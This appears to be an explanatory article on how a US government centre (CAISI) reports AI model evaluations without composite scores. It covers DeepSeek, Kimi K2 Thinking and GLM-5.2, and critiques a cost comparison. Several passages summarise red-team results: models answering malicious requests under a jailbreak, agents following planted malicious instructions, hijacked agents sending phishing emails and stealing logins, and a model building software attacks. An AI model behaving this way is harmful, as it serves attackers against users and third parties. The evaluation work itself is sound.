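Old results should stay available after an update. Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results of its Safety Index in a dated article that links to the live ranking. A buyer who chose a system in December can then show what the ranking looked like at the time.

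### How a US government centre reports without a total

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. NIST now calls it CAISSI. The center's published evaluations are a practical example of reporting without a total score, because they don't combine capability, safety and cost into one number.

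In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported separate findings on capability (which it calls performance), cost, security, censorship and adoption. On software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

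The gap in security was much larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Averaging all the findings would have combined these failures with a modest difference in price.

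The headline findings combine results from two DeepSeek models. The capability and cost comparisons use V3.1, while the security figures come from R1-0528, an older model. A buyer considering V3.1 needs security results for that model, and should look for a table with one row per model.

CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave results for capability, censorship and downloads, but not for cost or security. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, where GPT-5 scored 91.8%, but 40.0% on a cybersecurity test where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. Because the report separates the two languages, a company that serves Chinese speakers can use the figure that applies to its users.

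Readers can easily overlook the missing axes, because a report without a total doesn't look incomplete without them. A standard table with a column marked "not tested" would make the gap obvious. To compute a composite score, the designer would have had to guess the missing results or leave those axes out, and readers of the total might never have noticed.

### The dispute over a fair price comparison

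The choice of benchmarks can strongly affect how a model compares with others. CAISI (2026) found that on benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which it had fixed in advance and which includes private tests, the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI combines the capability results into one score, weighting five subject areas equally, but keeps cost separate. The evaluation includes no safety results.

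CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI presents this as evidence that V4 Pro costs less than "other models of similar capability", but GPT-5.4 mini was the only model in the comparison.

CAISI chose that model by removing American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks, and then those that cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. The second filter is open to criticism because a model with expensive tokens can still cost less per task if it uses few of them. CAISI might have removed an American model that would have beaten V4 Pro on cost, without checking its cost per task.

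Even the price per token is made up of separate prices for new input, input stored from earlier requests, and output. According to the prices CAISI lists, V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), about a fifth as much for stored input, and 23% less for output. If both models read 100,000 new tokens and write 10,000, V4 Pro would cost about 21 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 12 cents. If they also reread 5 million stored tokens, as an agent on a long job might, V4 Pro would cost 28 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 50. Deciding which models are too expensive per token therefore already requires weighting the three prices.

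CAISI also counted costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison fair for those tasks, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay for. CAISI excluded two of the nine benchmarks, one because its scoring didn't suit the method and the other because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

A better design would compare V4 Pro with every American model of similar measured capability, regardless of token price, and plot capability against cost per task. Readers could then see whether any American model was both more capable and cheaper per task. CAISI deserves credit for publishing its filter, the prices and the exclusions, because outsiders could not have found these weaknesses without them.

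### Stating which system each number describes

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both capability and safety, including resistance to hijacking and refusals of dangerous requests. It gives margins of error and describes the setup in detail, but leaves out cost. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of this Chinese open model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It also disclosed that it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

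Reporting the safety results separately showed a difference that a single refusal rate would have hidden. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even under a public jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

For the leading American models, however, CAISI tested capability with the outer layer of safeguards switched off and safety with it switched on. This is a sensible way to find out what the models could do, but the public can't get a system with both the measured capability and the measured safety. CAISI states this in an appendix.

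Readers also need to know what each margin of error represents. CAISI's charts of single benchmarks show standard errors, while its charts of overall capability show 95% confidence intervals, which extend about twice as far in each direction. A reader who mistook the standard errors for 95% confidence intervals would think the benchmark results were about twice as precise as they are.

### Readers who make their own totals

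One objection to publishing separate scores is that readers will combine them anyway, often badly. After the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates", reducing all the findings to one verdict without stating any weights. Journalists, salespeople and busy managers do the same, so a publisher who gives no overall score may leave someone less careful to combine the results.

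That is a fair argument for publishing a total alongside the separate scores, but not for replacing them with it. Someone who doubts Lutnick's verdict can judge the findings on capability, price and security separately. To show that an American model dominates in the strict sense, a reader would need one model that matched or beat the DeepSeek model on every axis, with all the results from the same configuration. If CAISI had published only an overall score, nobody outside it could have checked this.

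Publishers can also make careless totals harder to defend by reporting the weights at which the ranking changes. If the results page shows that A leads only when safety counts for less than about 36% of the total, a salesperson can still call A the winner, but a customer can ask why safety should count for so little.
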